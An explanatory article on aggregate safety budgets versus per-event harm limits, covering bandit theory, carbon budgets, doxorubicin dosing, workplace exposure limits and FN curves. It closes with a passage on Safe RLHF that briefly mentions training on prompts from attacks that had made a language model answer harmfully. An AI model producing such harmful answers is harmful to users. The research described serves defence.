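# Aggregate safety budgets and per-event limits: which harms can be budgeted and which must be prevented one by one

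## What is a safety budget, and how does it differ from a limit on each event?

An aggregate safety budget caps the total harm from many actions, people or periods, while a per-event limit caps the harm of each action, whatever happened before it. A household budget of 2,000 euros a month is an aggregate budget, because spending less in one week leaves more for the others. A motorway speed limit is a per-event limit, because driving slowly for an hour doesn't allow a driver to speed afterwards.

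A safety budget and a per-event limit can allow the same average harm. A budget of 100 units of harm over 1,000 actions averages 0.1 per action, the same as a limit of 0.1 on each action. But the two rules lead to different behaviour, and learning theory, the mathematical study of agents that improve by trial and error, explains exactly why.

### Rounds, rewards and costs

An agent, such as a program, a company or a doctor, acts over T rounds. In each round t it picks one action and receives two numbers, a reward that measures the good the action did and a cost cₜ that the rule assigns to the harm. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) uses the example of drug dosing, where a round is a patient, an action is a dose, the reward measures the drug's effect on the disease and the cost measures its toxicity.

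Mathematicians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and often call the actions "arms". The agent doesn't know at first what reward and cost each action brings, so it has to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain effects to learn about them. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It could be "always give the lowest dose", "toss a coin between two doses", or a long program that takes every result so far into account. Regret is how much worse the agent does over time than the best policy it is compared with. If the best policy would have earned a total reward of 700 and the agent earned 650, its regret is 50.

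Costs can also depend on chance. Suppose a dose makes one patient in five ill, and the rule counts an illness as a cost of 1. The expected cost of the dose, which is its average over chance, is 0.2, but the realised cost for any one patient is either 0 or 1. Two rules with the same threshold can therefore differ a good deal if one limits the expected cost and the other limits the realised cost.

### The two rules as formulas

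An aggregate budget of size B is a single inequality:

Σ cₜ ≤ B, with the sum running over all rounds t = 1, 2, …, T

A per-event limit with threshold τ is a list of T inequalities, one for each round:

cₜ ≤ τ, for every round t = 1, 2, …, T

If the per-round limit τ equals B/T, the budget B averaged over T rounds, then an agent that obeys the limit also obeys the budget, because T costs of at most B/T add up to at most B. An agent can also stay within the budget while some of its actions cost far more than B/T, as long as its other actions cost little enough to keep the total within B.

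Under a budget, the set of permitted actions also changes from round to round with the agent's history, whereas a limit on each round ignores that history, as Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) point out in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if no cost is negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when each cost is no larger than the budget remaining at that point. A budget is therefore a kind of per-event limit whose threshold falls as the budget is used. With a budget of 100 over 1,000 rounds, the threshold in the first round is 100, a thousand times the average allowance, so a single action could use the whole budget.

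### Bandits with knapsacks

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced the standard model of an aggregate budget. The agent has one or more resources, each with its own budget Bᵢ. Every action yields a random reward between 0 and 1 and uses a random amount, also between 0 and 1, of each resource. The probabilities of these outcomes are fixed for each action, but the agent does not know them at the start. Time is also a resource, with a budget of T units, and each round uses one. Play stops in the first round in which total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget, and only the reward from earlier rounds counts.

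The paper's examples are commercial. A shop with a fixed stock has to learn what price to ask a stream of customers, and an advertiser with a fixed sum to spend has to learn which advertisement people click on. The model becomes a safety rule when the limited resource is the amount of harm tolerated. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, interpret it this way, as a cap on the total number of adverse effects.

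Exploration does more harm in this model than in an ordinary bandit, because a poor choice wastes a round and also uses up part of the budget, which can leave too little for a better choice later. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, stress that a policy whose expected consumption fits the budget can still run out early if its realised consumption happens to be high. In their version, the agent must then take a "null" action, with no reward and no consumption, until the last round instead of stopping, so it still loses every later reward.

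Badanidiyuru and colleagues also show that under a budget the best policy is often a mixture of actions. Suppose there are ten resources with 50 units each, and ten actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of its own resource. An agent that sticks to one action collects a total reward of 50 before its resource runs out, while one that rotates through all ten collects 500. The researchers therefore measure regret against the best policy of any kind, including policies that take the remaining supplies into account, rather than against the best single action.

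Most versions assume that actions can only use up the budget. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) lets some actions refill it, as when a shop restocks. The counterpart for harm would be an action that repairs or offsets earlier damage, which is possible for some harms but not others.

### Budgets when actions change the situation

In a bandit the agent faces the same kind of choice in every round. A robot or a car does not: what it does now determines where it will be next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, in which the agent is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A policy then maps each state to an action, or to odds over actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs and a cap on them, and the literature generally credits the formulation to Eitan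 Altman's 1999 book on the subject. The agent maximises its expected total reward subject to

E[Σ cₜ] ≤ B

where E stands for the average over chance. Many versions also discount the costs, so that later harm counts for less. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still describe a cap on expected cumulative cost as a common approach to safe reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward while trying to keep them out of trouble.

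This cap is looser than the one in bandits with knapsacks. It limits the average over all possible runs, and play does not stop when a particular run goes over. For example, a policy that gives 500 patients the dose that makes one in five ill has an expected total of exactly 100 illnesses, so it meets a budget of 100. The realised total will still exceed 100 in nearly half of all runs. Wachi and colleagues list a stricter version that requires the realised total to stay within the budget with probability 1, and they note that rules of that type usually reduce the agent's reward.

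### Safe bandits

Work on per-event limits is called safe bandits. Amani and colleagues motivate it with the example of a power grid operator who steers demand while still learning how customers respond. The operator has to keep the grid within its operating constraints in every round, and staying well within them earlier in the day does not make up for a violation now.

In each round, the agent may choose only actions whose cost is at or below the threshold, but at first it does not know which actions those are. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) assumes that the agent knows one safe action in advance, and calls this knowledge "absolutely necessary" for its problem, because the limit already applies in the first round. Dragazis and Pacchiano do not need the assumption because their agent can always give a dose of zero. Under a budget, the agent does not need to know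 a safe action in advance, because it can try an unknown action and, if it proves harmful, count the harm against the budget.

Researchers disagree about what should stay below the threshold τ. Amani and colleagues, like most of the field, bound the expected cost of an action. Dragazis and Pacchiano argue that this may be too weak where stronger actions are also less predictable, as with high doses or fast driving, because the average can look acceptable while single outcomes are catastrophic. They instead require the realised cost to stay below τ with a probability of at least 1 − δ in each round, where δ is a small number chosen by the user.

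### A worked example: 700 against 400

Suppose an agent acts for 1,000 rounds and chooses between two actions in each round. The free action has a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0. The costly action has a reward of 1.0 and a cost of 0.2. These values never vary, and the agent knows them from the start, so the outcomes don't depend on chance.

Suppose the agent has a budget of 100 for 1,000 rounds. Each time it takes the action that uses budget instead of the one that doesn't, it gains 0.6 in reward and uses 0.2 units of budget. The budget allows 500 of these rounds, so the best plan is to take each action 500 times, for a reward of 500 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.4 = 700. The standard upper bound, which Feng and colleagues use, shows that no policy does better. It is calculated from the mixture of actions with the highest average reward among those whose average budget use is at most B/T per round, here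 100/1,000 = 0.1. That mixture takes each action half the time and earns 0.7 per round.

If a limit of 0.1 on each round replaces the budget, the allowed average stays the same, but the costly action breaks the limit every time. The agent therefore has to take the free action all 1,000 times, and it earns 400.

| Rule | Best the agent can do | Reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 100 over all rounds | 500 rounds of each action | 700 | 100 |
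| Limit of 0.1 on every round | Free action throughout | 400 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.2 on every round | Costly action throughout | 1,000 | 200 |

No fixed threshold yields 700. Any threshold below 0.2 yields 400, and any threshold of 0.2 or more lets the agent take the costly action every time and do twice the harm that the budget permits. In the knapsack model, an agent that takes the costly action in every round from the start also falls short of 700, because it exceeds the budget in round 501 and has to stop at 500.

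An agent that always takes the harmless action has a regret of 300 under the budget, because it leaves 100 units of permitted harm unused, but its regret is zero under the per-event limit of 0.1.

The result in this example depends heavily on two features. The first is that the agent has no action between the other two. If there were a third action halfway between them, with a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.1, the agent could take it every time, obey the limit and earn the same 700. A doctor who can adjust a dose smoothly may come close to having such an option, but one deciding whether to operate does not.

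The other is that the limit applies to the action the agent takes. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, apply it instead to the policy's expected cost, averaged over its random choices. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every round to decide whether to take the costly action has an expected cost of 0.1 per round, so it meets the limit, and it earns 700 on average. Chen and colleagues object that such a policy is safe only in aggregate. The agent still takes the costly action, at its full cost of 0.2, in about half of the rounds.

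### Banking and spending

The extra 300 comes from moving permission to do harm from one round to another. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) describes this as "banking" in the low-harm rounds and "spending" in the high-harm ones. Its measure of violation shows how a budget differs from a per-event limit. A budget sums cₜ − τ over all rounds, so rounds below the threshold offset rounds above it. With 500 rounds of each action and τ at 0.1, the harmful rounds exceed the threshold by a total of 50, the harmless rounds fall below it by a total of 50, and the sum is zero. Under a per-event limit, a round below the threshold counts as zero, so the same 1,000 rounds show a violation of 50.

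*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a controller that sets a threshold in each round by dividing the remaining budget by the number of rounds left, and blocks any action whose cost exceeds it. (The controller also tightens the threshold in heavy traffic, which does not matter here.) In the example, the threshold starts at 0.1, so the costly action is blocked. Each round without cost leaves the same budget for fewer rounds, so the threshold rises. After 500 rounds it reaches 100/500 = 0.2, and the costly action is available from then until the end, for a total of 700.

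A plain budget limits only the total harm, so the agent doesn't have to take the harmless action first. It can take the harmful action in rounds 1 to 500 and the harmless one afterwards. The total is again 100, but all the harm falls in the first half.

Carrying savings forward makes sense for the shop, because a coat left unsold on Monday can be sold on Tuesday and the owner cares about the total. Harm can be budgeted in the same way when its units are interchangeable, so that only the sum matters. For the drug trial, however, Chen and colleagues write that it "does no good" to alternate ineffective placebos with effective but harmful doses, although the average toxicity may be acceptable. The patients on placebos bring the average down, but other patients bear the harm. On the power grid, quiet hours do nothing to protect the lines during an overload. The knapsack model also understates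 ruin, since the worst that can happen in it is that the agent stops earning early. Whether an agent may spend what it has saved therefore depends on facts about the harm that neither formula contains: whether a unit in one round can stand in for a unit in another, who bears each unit, and whether the damage leaves any later rounds in which to make up for it.

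## Which harms can be added up?

Harm that an agent can save and spend in this way is fungible, which requires five conditions to hold, at least roughly:

- The harm depends on the sum of the units, and not on when or where they occur.
- A unit that falls on one victim can stand in for a unit that falls on another.
- Each unit is small beside the budget, so no single action can use up most of it.
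- Someone can measure the spending while part of the budget is left.
- Whoever exhausts the budget survives and can carry on.

The condition about victims has a mathematical side. Write xᵢ for the number of units that person i receives and h(x) for the harm that x units do to one person. The total harm to n people is

H = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ)

If each unit does the same damage k, total harm is H = k × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ), so a cap on the sum of the units also caps the harm. If later units do more damage than earlier ones, the same sum can cause different amounts of harm depending on how the units are distributed. For example, if x units cause a person harm h(x) = x², two people with 5 units each suffer 25 + 25 = 50 in total, while one person with all 10 suffers 100. The same holds when the units are spread over days or places instead of people.

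### Money

Financial losses meet nearly all the conditions. Suppose a card company accepts up to 1 million euros of fraud a year. After adjusting for interest, a euro lost in March reduces its profit as much as a euro lost in October. Whose card the thief used doesn't matter, as long as the company refunds every customer. A typical fraud costs a few hundred euros, and the company can check the running total every evening. If the million is gone by November, the company can tighten its checks or borrow.

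Without the refund, 1,000 euros stolen from a pensioner would do more harm than 1,000 euros stolen from a millionaire, and the total would not show the difference.

The size of each loss matters too. A hundred frauds of 50,000 euros add up to the same amount as one fraud of 5 million. If the company has reserves of 5 million, it can notice the pattern and stop it after twenty of the smaller frauds, when it has lost 1 million, whereas the single large fraud bankrupts it without warning.

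### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide (CO2) is probably the closest physical counterpart to money. It mixes around the globe, so a tonne from a power station in India warms the planet as much as a tonne from a car in Germany. Much of it also stays in the air for centuries, so the year of emission matters little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted warm the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

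Because warming is close to proportional to total CO2 emissions, researchers can turn a limit on temperature into a limit on tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's newest accounts, in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), put the remaining budget for 1.5°C of warming at 150 billion tonnes and project emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. At that rate, the budget would last about three and a half years.

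A year earlier the Global Carbon Project gave budgets for three temperatures: 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. The step from 1.5 to 1.7°C takes 355 billion tonnes and the step from 1.7 to 2°C takes 530 billion, which is about 1,770 billion tonnes per degree in both cases. This is not an independent test, since such budgets build on the proportional relation in the first place. It does show that the researchers expect a tonne to do about the same work at 1.9°C as at 1.6°C. (At this rate 1,000 billion tonnes go with about 0.56°C, more than the IPCC's 0.45°C, because the budgets also leave room for warming from methane and other pollutants.)

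Governments can measure emissions fairly well, but the size of the carbon budget is less certain. Subtracting the 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026 from the earlier estimate of 170 billion leaves about 127 billion, but the newest estimate is 150 billion. The estimate of the budget itself must therefore have risen by some 23 billion tonnes, or about half a year's emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* gives a budget for a 50% likelihood of staying under 1.5°C, so emitting exactly that amount would still leave an even chance of passing the limit.

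Emissions can continue after the carbon budget runs out. The world then overshoots the temperature limit and can return to it only by removing CO2 from the air. So far, removal is small compared with emissions. According to the Global Carbon Project, novel removal methods, meaning those other than conventional ones such as planting forests, offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions. With fossil emissions at 38.2 billion tonnes a year, that is less than about 2.2 million tonnes. New forests remove far more, but only around half of what permanent deforestation releases.

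Repayment might not undo the damage either. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing even if the temperature stops rising. Suppose the world warms to 1.8°C and then removes enough CO2 to return to 1.5°C, but an ice sheet passes its tipping point on the way. Total net emissions are about the same as in a world that stopped at 1.5°C, but the harm is much greater. There are signs that parts of the climate system can switch from absorbing CO2 to emitting it. The Global Carbon Project (2025) found that climate change and deforestation together had caused this switch in the tropical forests of Southeast Asia and in large parts of those in South America.

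The carbon budget works as a budget for warming but only roughly as a budget for harm, because harm may not add up the way emissions do. A further tenth of a degree can do more damage at 1.5°C than it did at 0.5°C, and the people harmed are often not the people who burned the fuel.

### A drug with a lifetime limit

Doxorubicin, a widely used chemotherapy drug, causes heart damage that accumulates. Doctors therefore keep a running total of each patient's doses, in milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²). Pfizer's *Doxorubicin*, the prescribing information for the drug, instructs them to include earlier doses of related drugs in that total. A standard course after breast cancer surgery is four doses of 60 mg/m², or 240 mg/m² in total. Among 1,492 women who received it in trials, 0.1% developed symptoms of heart dysfunction.

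The risk rises steeply at higher total doses. Swain, Whaley and Ewer (2003), in *Congestive Heart Failure in Patients Treated with Doxorubicin*, analysed 630 patients from three cancer trials who had received doxorubicin with a placebo instead of a medicine that protects the heart. A cardiologist who did not know which patients had received the protective medicine attributed 32 cases of heart failure to doxorubicin. The researchers then estimated the share of patients who would have developed heart failure by each total dose, using a survival curve with dose in place of time.

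| Total dose (mg/m²) | Patients still at risk | New cases at this step | Estimated share with heart failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 388 | 6 | 1.7% |
| 400 | 131 | 4 | 4.7% |
| 450 | 90 | 3 | 7.9% |
| 500 | 71 | 6 | 15.7% |
| 550 | 41 | 5 | 26.0% |
| 600 | 23 | 2 | 32.4% |
| 650 | 13 | 3 | 48.0% |

The same 50 mg/m² does more harm the later a patient receives it. At the 450 step, 3 of 90 patients developed heart failure, or about 3%. At the 550 step, 5 of 41 did, or about 12%.

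The figures at the top of the table are based on very few people. The standard error at 650 mg/m² is 9.4 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be between 30% and 66%. An earlier analysis by Von Hoff and colleagues, which Swain and colleagues set out to check, estimated much lower risks of 3% at 400 mg/m², 7% at 550 and 18% at 700. In both studies, though, the first 400 mg/m² add less risk than the next 150.

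The lifetime cap on doxorubicin therefore has to apply to each patient separately, not to a total shared between patients. By Swain and colleagues' estimates, two patients who each receive 400 mg/m² have 0.09 expected cases of heart failure between them. If one receives 700 mg/m² and the other 100, the total dose is the same, but the expected number of cases is about 0.48, five times as many. The review *Mitochondrial-Targeted Therapy for Doxorubicin-Induced Cardiotoxicity* gives a recommended maximum of 400 to 450 mg/m² and reports that about half of patients die within two years of developing heart failure.

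Even for one patient, the risk depends on timing and age as well as total dose. Von Hoff and colleagues found less heart failure among patients who received the drug weekly than among those who received it every three weeks. In the trials that Swain and colleagues analysed, patients older than 65 developed heart failure at about three times the rate of younger ones at total doses above 400 mg/m², though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 7.7.

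Doctors also can't see how much of the heart's reserve is left. The usual test measures the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. In 21 of the 32 patients with heart failure, it had fallen by no more than 30 percentage points during the trial, and Swain and colleagues concluded that the test does not predict heart failure accurately. Heart damage can also appear several years after treatment. Doctors track the dose in milligrams instead because it is easy to count.

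Doxorubicin also has a limit on each dose, because it temporarily suppresses the bone marrow, which makes white blood cells. The white cell count reaches its lowest point 10 to 14 days after a dose and usually recovers by day 21, when the next dose is due. Pfizer recommends at most 75 mg/m² at a time and delaying the next dose if a severely low count has not improved. A patient who took 400 mg/m² in one day would stay within the lifetime cap but could easily die of infection.

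### Workplace air

In workplace air, both kinds of rule apply to a single shift. For carbon disulfide, an industrial solvent, *Table Z-2* of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets an eight-hour average limit of 20 parts per million (ppm) and a ceiling of 30 ppm. The concentration may exceed the ceiling only for a peak of up to 100 ppm that lasts no longer than 30 minutes in the shift.

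The eight-hour average is an aggregate budget of 20 × 8 = 160 ppm-hours. If it were the only limit, a worker could breathe 960 ppm for ten minutes and clean air for the rest of the day. The ceiling and the peak limit prevent this, but the average still applies. A worker who spends 30 minutes at 100 ppm uses 50 ppm-hours, which leaves 110 for the other seven and a half hours, an average of less than 15 ppm. In an older edition of the rule, OSHA explained that such a peak "must be compensated" by lower exposure in the same shift.

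In its example, a worker who breathes benzene above the 25 ppm ceiling for ten minutes then has to breathe air below 10 ppm until the shift's average is back at 10 ppm.

Two limits make sense because one substance can do two kinds of damage. Years of exposure to carbon disulfide harm the nerves, and the accumulated amount is a reasonable guide to such slow damage. A high concentration can make a worker dizzy or unconscious within minutes, even if the air was clean earlier that day. Haber's rule, which assumes that harm depends solely on concentration multiplied by time, holds only over limited ranges.

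Some regulators also restrict the frequency and spacing of exposures. Many substances have a short-term limit, usually an average over 15 minutes, that is higher than the eight-hour average limit. Michigan's workplace regulator, MIOSHA, allows exposures between the two limits at most four times in a shift and at least 60 minutes apart. A plain budget has no such rule. Workers also cannot carry unused exposure over to another day, so someone who breathed clean air on Monday gets the same 160 ppm-hours on Tuesday as everyone else.

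Whether exposures add up depends on whether the body can cope with small amounts. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), described two types of limit. If a substance had a threshold below which it did no harm, HSE set the limit by applying a safety factor to the highest exposure without observed ill effects. It tolerated short excursions above that limit. If a substance had no identifiable threshold and its effects were serious, HSE set a maximum that no exposure could exceed, and employers had to keep exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable.

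If a substance is harmless below some threshold, the total exposure across many workers is a poor guide to harm. A thousand workers who each stay below the threshold are unharmed, while ten workers who share the same total may all fall ill. The total is more meaningful for a substance with no threshold, because every unit of exposure does some harm. However, HSE conceded that regulators can rarely link exposure over time to a probability of harm, and named chrysotile asbestos and lung cancer as an exception. Most limits therefore rest on a rough idea of how harm rises with exposure.

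### Mercury

Mercury emissions are difficult to add up because it matters where they occur. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule that capped mercury emissions from coal-fired power stations nationally, at 38 tons a year from 2010 and 15 tons from 2018. Power stations could trade permits under the cap, so one that found it expensive to cut emissions could pay another to cut more.

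Critics objected that trading mercury permits would leave local hot spots. Some of the mercury leaves the chimney in an oxidised form, which rain can wash out fairly close by. Bacteria in lakes and wetlands turn it into methylmercury, which builds up in fish and can harm the brains of unborn children whose mothers eat them. Suppose two power stations beside different lakes each emit 100 kg a year, and a new cap halves the total. If both cut to 50 kg, both lakes improve. If one cuts to zero and sells its permits to the other, the total is the same, but the second lake is as polluted as before, and the families who fish there gain nothing from the first lake being cleaner.

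The EPA replied that hot spots were unlikely, partly because the largest emitters could cut emissions most cheaply and so would sell permits rather than buy them. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2008 on other grounds, so the trading never got a real test. The objection applies less to elemental mercury, which can stay in the air for months and travel around the world. A cap with trading suits that form about as well as it suits CO2. Trading permits for oxidised mercury would also require a limit for each power station or region.

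### Can deaths be counted in a sum?

Governments routinely add up deaths, even though nobody can repair a death or make up for it to the person who died. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff describes the usual method, risk cost-benefit analysis, which uses the cost of a safety measure, the number of deaths it is expected to prevent, and the official monetary value of preventing one death. If a crash barrier costs 6 million euros and should prevent three deaths, it costs 2 million per death prevented, and the method favours building it if the official value is higher.

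The deaths in this calculation are expected deaths. Before the event nobody knows who will die, so each person bears a small risk, and small risks are much easier to trade for other goods than lives are. The argument weakens when a few people bear most of the risk. One expected death a year, spread over a million people, is an annual risk of one in a million each, which HSE considers broadly acceptable. Spread over 1,000 people, the same expected death is an annual risk of one in 1,000 each, ten times HSE's limit of one in 10,000 for members of the public.

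HSE calls a limit on individual risk an equity-based criterion and the weighing of costs against benefits a utility-based criterion. It notes that a utility-based criterion sets no upper bound on risk, and it applies the individual limit first, then weighs costs against benefits below that limit. For workers the limit is a one in 1,000 risk of death a year, which would come to about 4% over a 40-year career. Actual rates in industry are much lower. In British agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing, excluding sea fishing, the rate in 1999/2000 was one in 12,984.

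### One accident with 100 deaths, or 100 accidents with one

Limits on individual risk don't settle whether it matters that many people die in a single event. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson compares the train fire at Kaprun, Austria, which killed 155 people, with the country's 552 road deaths in 2010. The regional governor called the fire a catastrophe, but few would call the road deaths one.

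The best argument for giving large accidents extra weight is that they can destroy more than individual lives. Stefánsson imagines a remote village with two doctors, Ann and Bob. Under one plan, exactly one of them dies, with equal odds for each. Under the other, there is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does. Each plan has one expected death, but only the second can leave the village without a doctor. The second plan is "more catastrophic" by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's definition, because it concentrates the same expected deaths in a rarer, larger event. Stefánsson also notes in the second plan's favour that Ann and Bob share the same fate, so avoiding catastrophe can conflict with equality.

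Engineers put extra weight on large accidents with frequency-number curves, or FN curves. F(n) is the expected number of accidents per year that kill n or more people. A regulator draws a criterion line, usually of the form

C(n) = L / n^α

and a system is tolerable if F(n) ≤ C(n) for every n. L is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α sets how strict the line becomes for larger ones. With L = 1 and α = 1, an accident that kills 10 people may happen once in 10 years and one that kills 100 once in 100 years. Each amounts to one expected death a year, so Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, treats a slope of 1 as neutral. With α = 2 the accident that kills 100 may happen only once in 10,000 years, which makes the line a hundred times stricter per expected death than it is for single deaths.

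HSE applied the idea to major industrial sites, proposing that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the chemical and oil installations on Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the criterion might not suit other dangers, such as dam bursts or stadium crushes.

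The criterion line works like a list of per-event limits, one for each size of accident. A system that stays far below the line for accidents with 10 deaths still may not exceed it for accidents with 100.

### The objection that the line is inconsistent

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that FN-criterion lines give unreasonable and inconsistent results. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the argument with an example. They score a system by v, the largest value of F(n)/C(n) over all n, where F(n) is the frequency of accidents with n or more deaths and C(n) is the highest frequency the line allows. A system is just tolerable at v = 1, where it touches the line, and intolerable above that.

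The score therefore depends on a single point of the curve. If the line is C(n) = 1/n, a system whose only accidents kill 100 people, once in 100 years, has v = 1 and one expected death a year. A system whose curve runs exactly along the line from 1 death to 100 also has v = 1. Its expected deaths per year are the sum of F(n) over all n, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. The two systems get the same score although the second kills about five times as many people on average.

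The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines two systems. System 1 has an accident with 10 deaths once in 10 years, and system 2 has one with 100 deaths once in 100 years. Against the line 1/n, both are just tolerable:

v₁ = 0.1 × 10 = 1 and v₂ = 0.01 × 100 = 1

Suppose the regulator now assesses them as one system, with the two allowances added together, so that the line is 2/n. The frequency of accidents with at least 10 deaths is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, and the score is

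v = 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55

Two systems that are each just tolerable should be just tolerable together, yet their combined score is far below 1. This means that two systems that would each be refused alone can be allowed together. If both accidents were 1.5 times as frequent, each system alone would score 1.5 and fail, but the pair would score about 0.83 and pass.

Keeping the line at 1/n for the pair doesn't help, because the score is then 1.1 and two systems that are tolerable separately become intolerable together. In practice, the outcome depends on what the regulator treats as one system. HSE's criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, so a site with two owners gets two allowances.

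Evans and Verlander instead recommend minimising expected disutility, which means the average harm from accidents. These averages can be added across systems. In the example, each system has one expected death a year, so together they have two. The rule also allows extra weight on large accidents. If a regulator believes that 100 deaths at once are as bad as 150 separate ones, system 2 counts as 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 and system 1 as 1, and the total is 2.5 whether they are assessed together or apart. Evans and Verlander's argument therefore defeats one way of limiting large accidents, but leaves open whether large accidents deserve extra weight.

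Surveys and experiments give little support for giving extra weight to catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of how people judge catastrophic risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for sites with major accident hazards, Britain's HSE asks assessors to take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But under its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks.

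### Irreversible for whom?

The deaths on Austrian roads and the deaths of the two village doctors are equally final for the people who die, but they differ in what is left afterwards. After a year with 552 road deaths, Austria still has roads, hospitals and a government that can study the accidents and lower a speed limit. The village has no medical care once both doctors are dead, and there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

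Suppose an activity brings a benefit of 10 a year for 100 years. An accident at the end of the first year that does damage of 50 reduces the total from 1,000 to 950. If the accident also ends the activity, the 990 in benefits from the later years is lost too. A budget that records 50 in both cases misses most of the loss in the second, so an activity has to be able to survive using up its whole budget.

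The kind of harm an event causes depends on the size of the group it affects. A country can survive a hundred deaths, but the same loss can end a village of 150 people.

### Which harms pass

| Harm | Where a total is a good guide | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Nearly everywhere, if those who lose it get it back | A single loss larger than the reserves |
| Carbon dioxide | Warming from cumulative emissions | Tipping points, and overshoot that nobody can reverse |
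| Doxorubicin | Low totals in one patient | Totals above about 400 mg/m², and any sharing between patients |
| Workplace chemicals | One worker's shift, below the ceiling | Short peaks, and totals over many workers if there is a threshold |
| Mercury | The elemental form, which spreads worldwide | The oxidised form, near the source |
| Expected deaths | Small risks spread over many people | Risks concentrated on a few, and accidents that end a community |

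Financial losses can be added up, and so can CO2 emissions when the concern is global warming. Oxidised mercury emissions can be added up only if local limits also apply. Any harm that ends the activity cannot be added up at all, because no later saving can make up for it.

Harms from the drug and the workplace chemicals, and expected deaths, can be added up only below a threshold, which has to apply to each person or each exposure. On the lower part of a harm curve that bends upward, each extra unit does little damage, and about as much as the one before, so a total is a fair summary. A per-event limit keeps every patient or worker on that part of the curve. Rules for drug trials and rocket launches combine totals and per-event limits in a similar way. But an accident that would leave nobody alive to track the total has no lower part of the curve to stay on, so only its probability can be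 limited.

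## What does a limit on the average let through?

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, and very different patterns of harm can have the same average. Even severe harm can get past the limit if it is rare enough to barely move the average. Common harm can also get past it if very safe cases elsewhere bring the average back down.

### A small cost every time, or a huge one very rarely

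Suppose action A always causes 0.01 units of harm, while action B causes 10,000 units one time in a million and none otherwise. B's expected harm is 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01, the same as A's, so a cap on expected harm allows both or neither.

In a run of 1,000 rounds, A costs exactly 10. B costs nothing in about 999 such runs out of 1,000, and at least 10,000 in the remaining one. As with the card frauds, B's one large loss can ruin a company that could easily absorb A's small ones.

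Testing makes B look even better. A developer who tries each action 1,000 times has a 99.9% chance of seeing no harm from B, and will probably conclude that B is safer. The developer would need about 3 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing B's bad outcome even once.

### Safe RLHF

The best-studied case of safe answers making up for unsafe ones is the training of language models. Most developers use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" is trained to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers with high rewards. A single reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful.

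In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers ranked answers once for each, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

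They first wrote the safety rule as a per-event limit, for every prompt x and every answer y that the model might give:

C(y, x) ≤ 0

Guaranteeing this for all possible answers is hard with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

where d is a margin that the developer chooses. Training then maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ works like a price on harm. The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the average is below it. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed prices between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the moving price did.

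The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model built on Meta's LLaMA. Starting in the second round, they added prompts from deliberate attacks that had made the model give harmful answers. Crowdworkers rated 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round.

### Safety compensation

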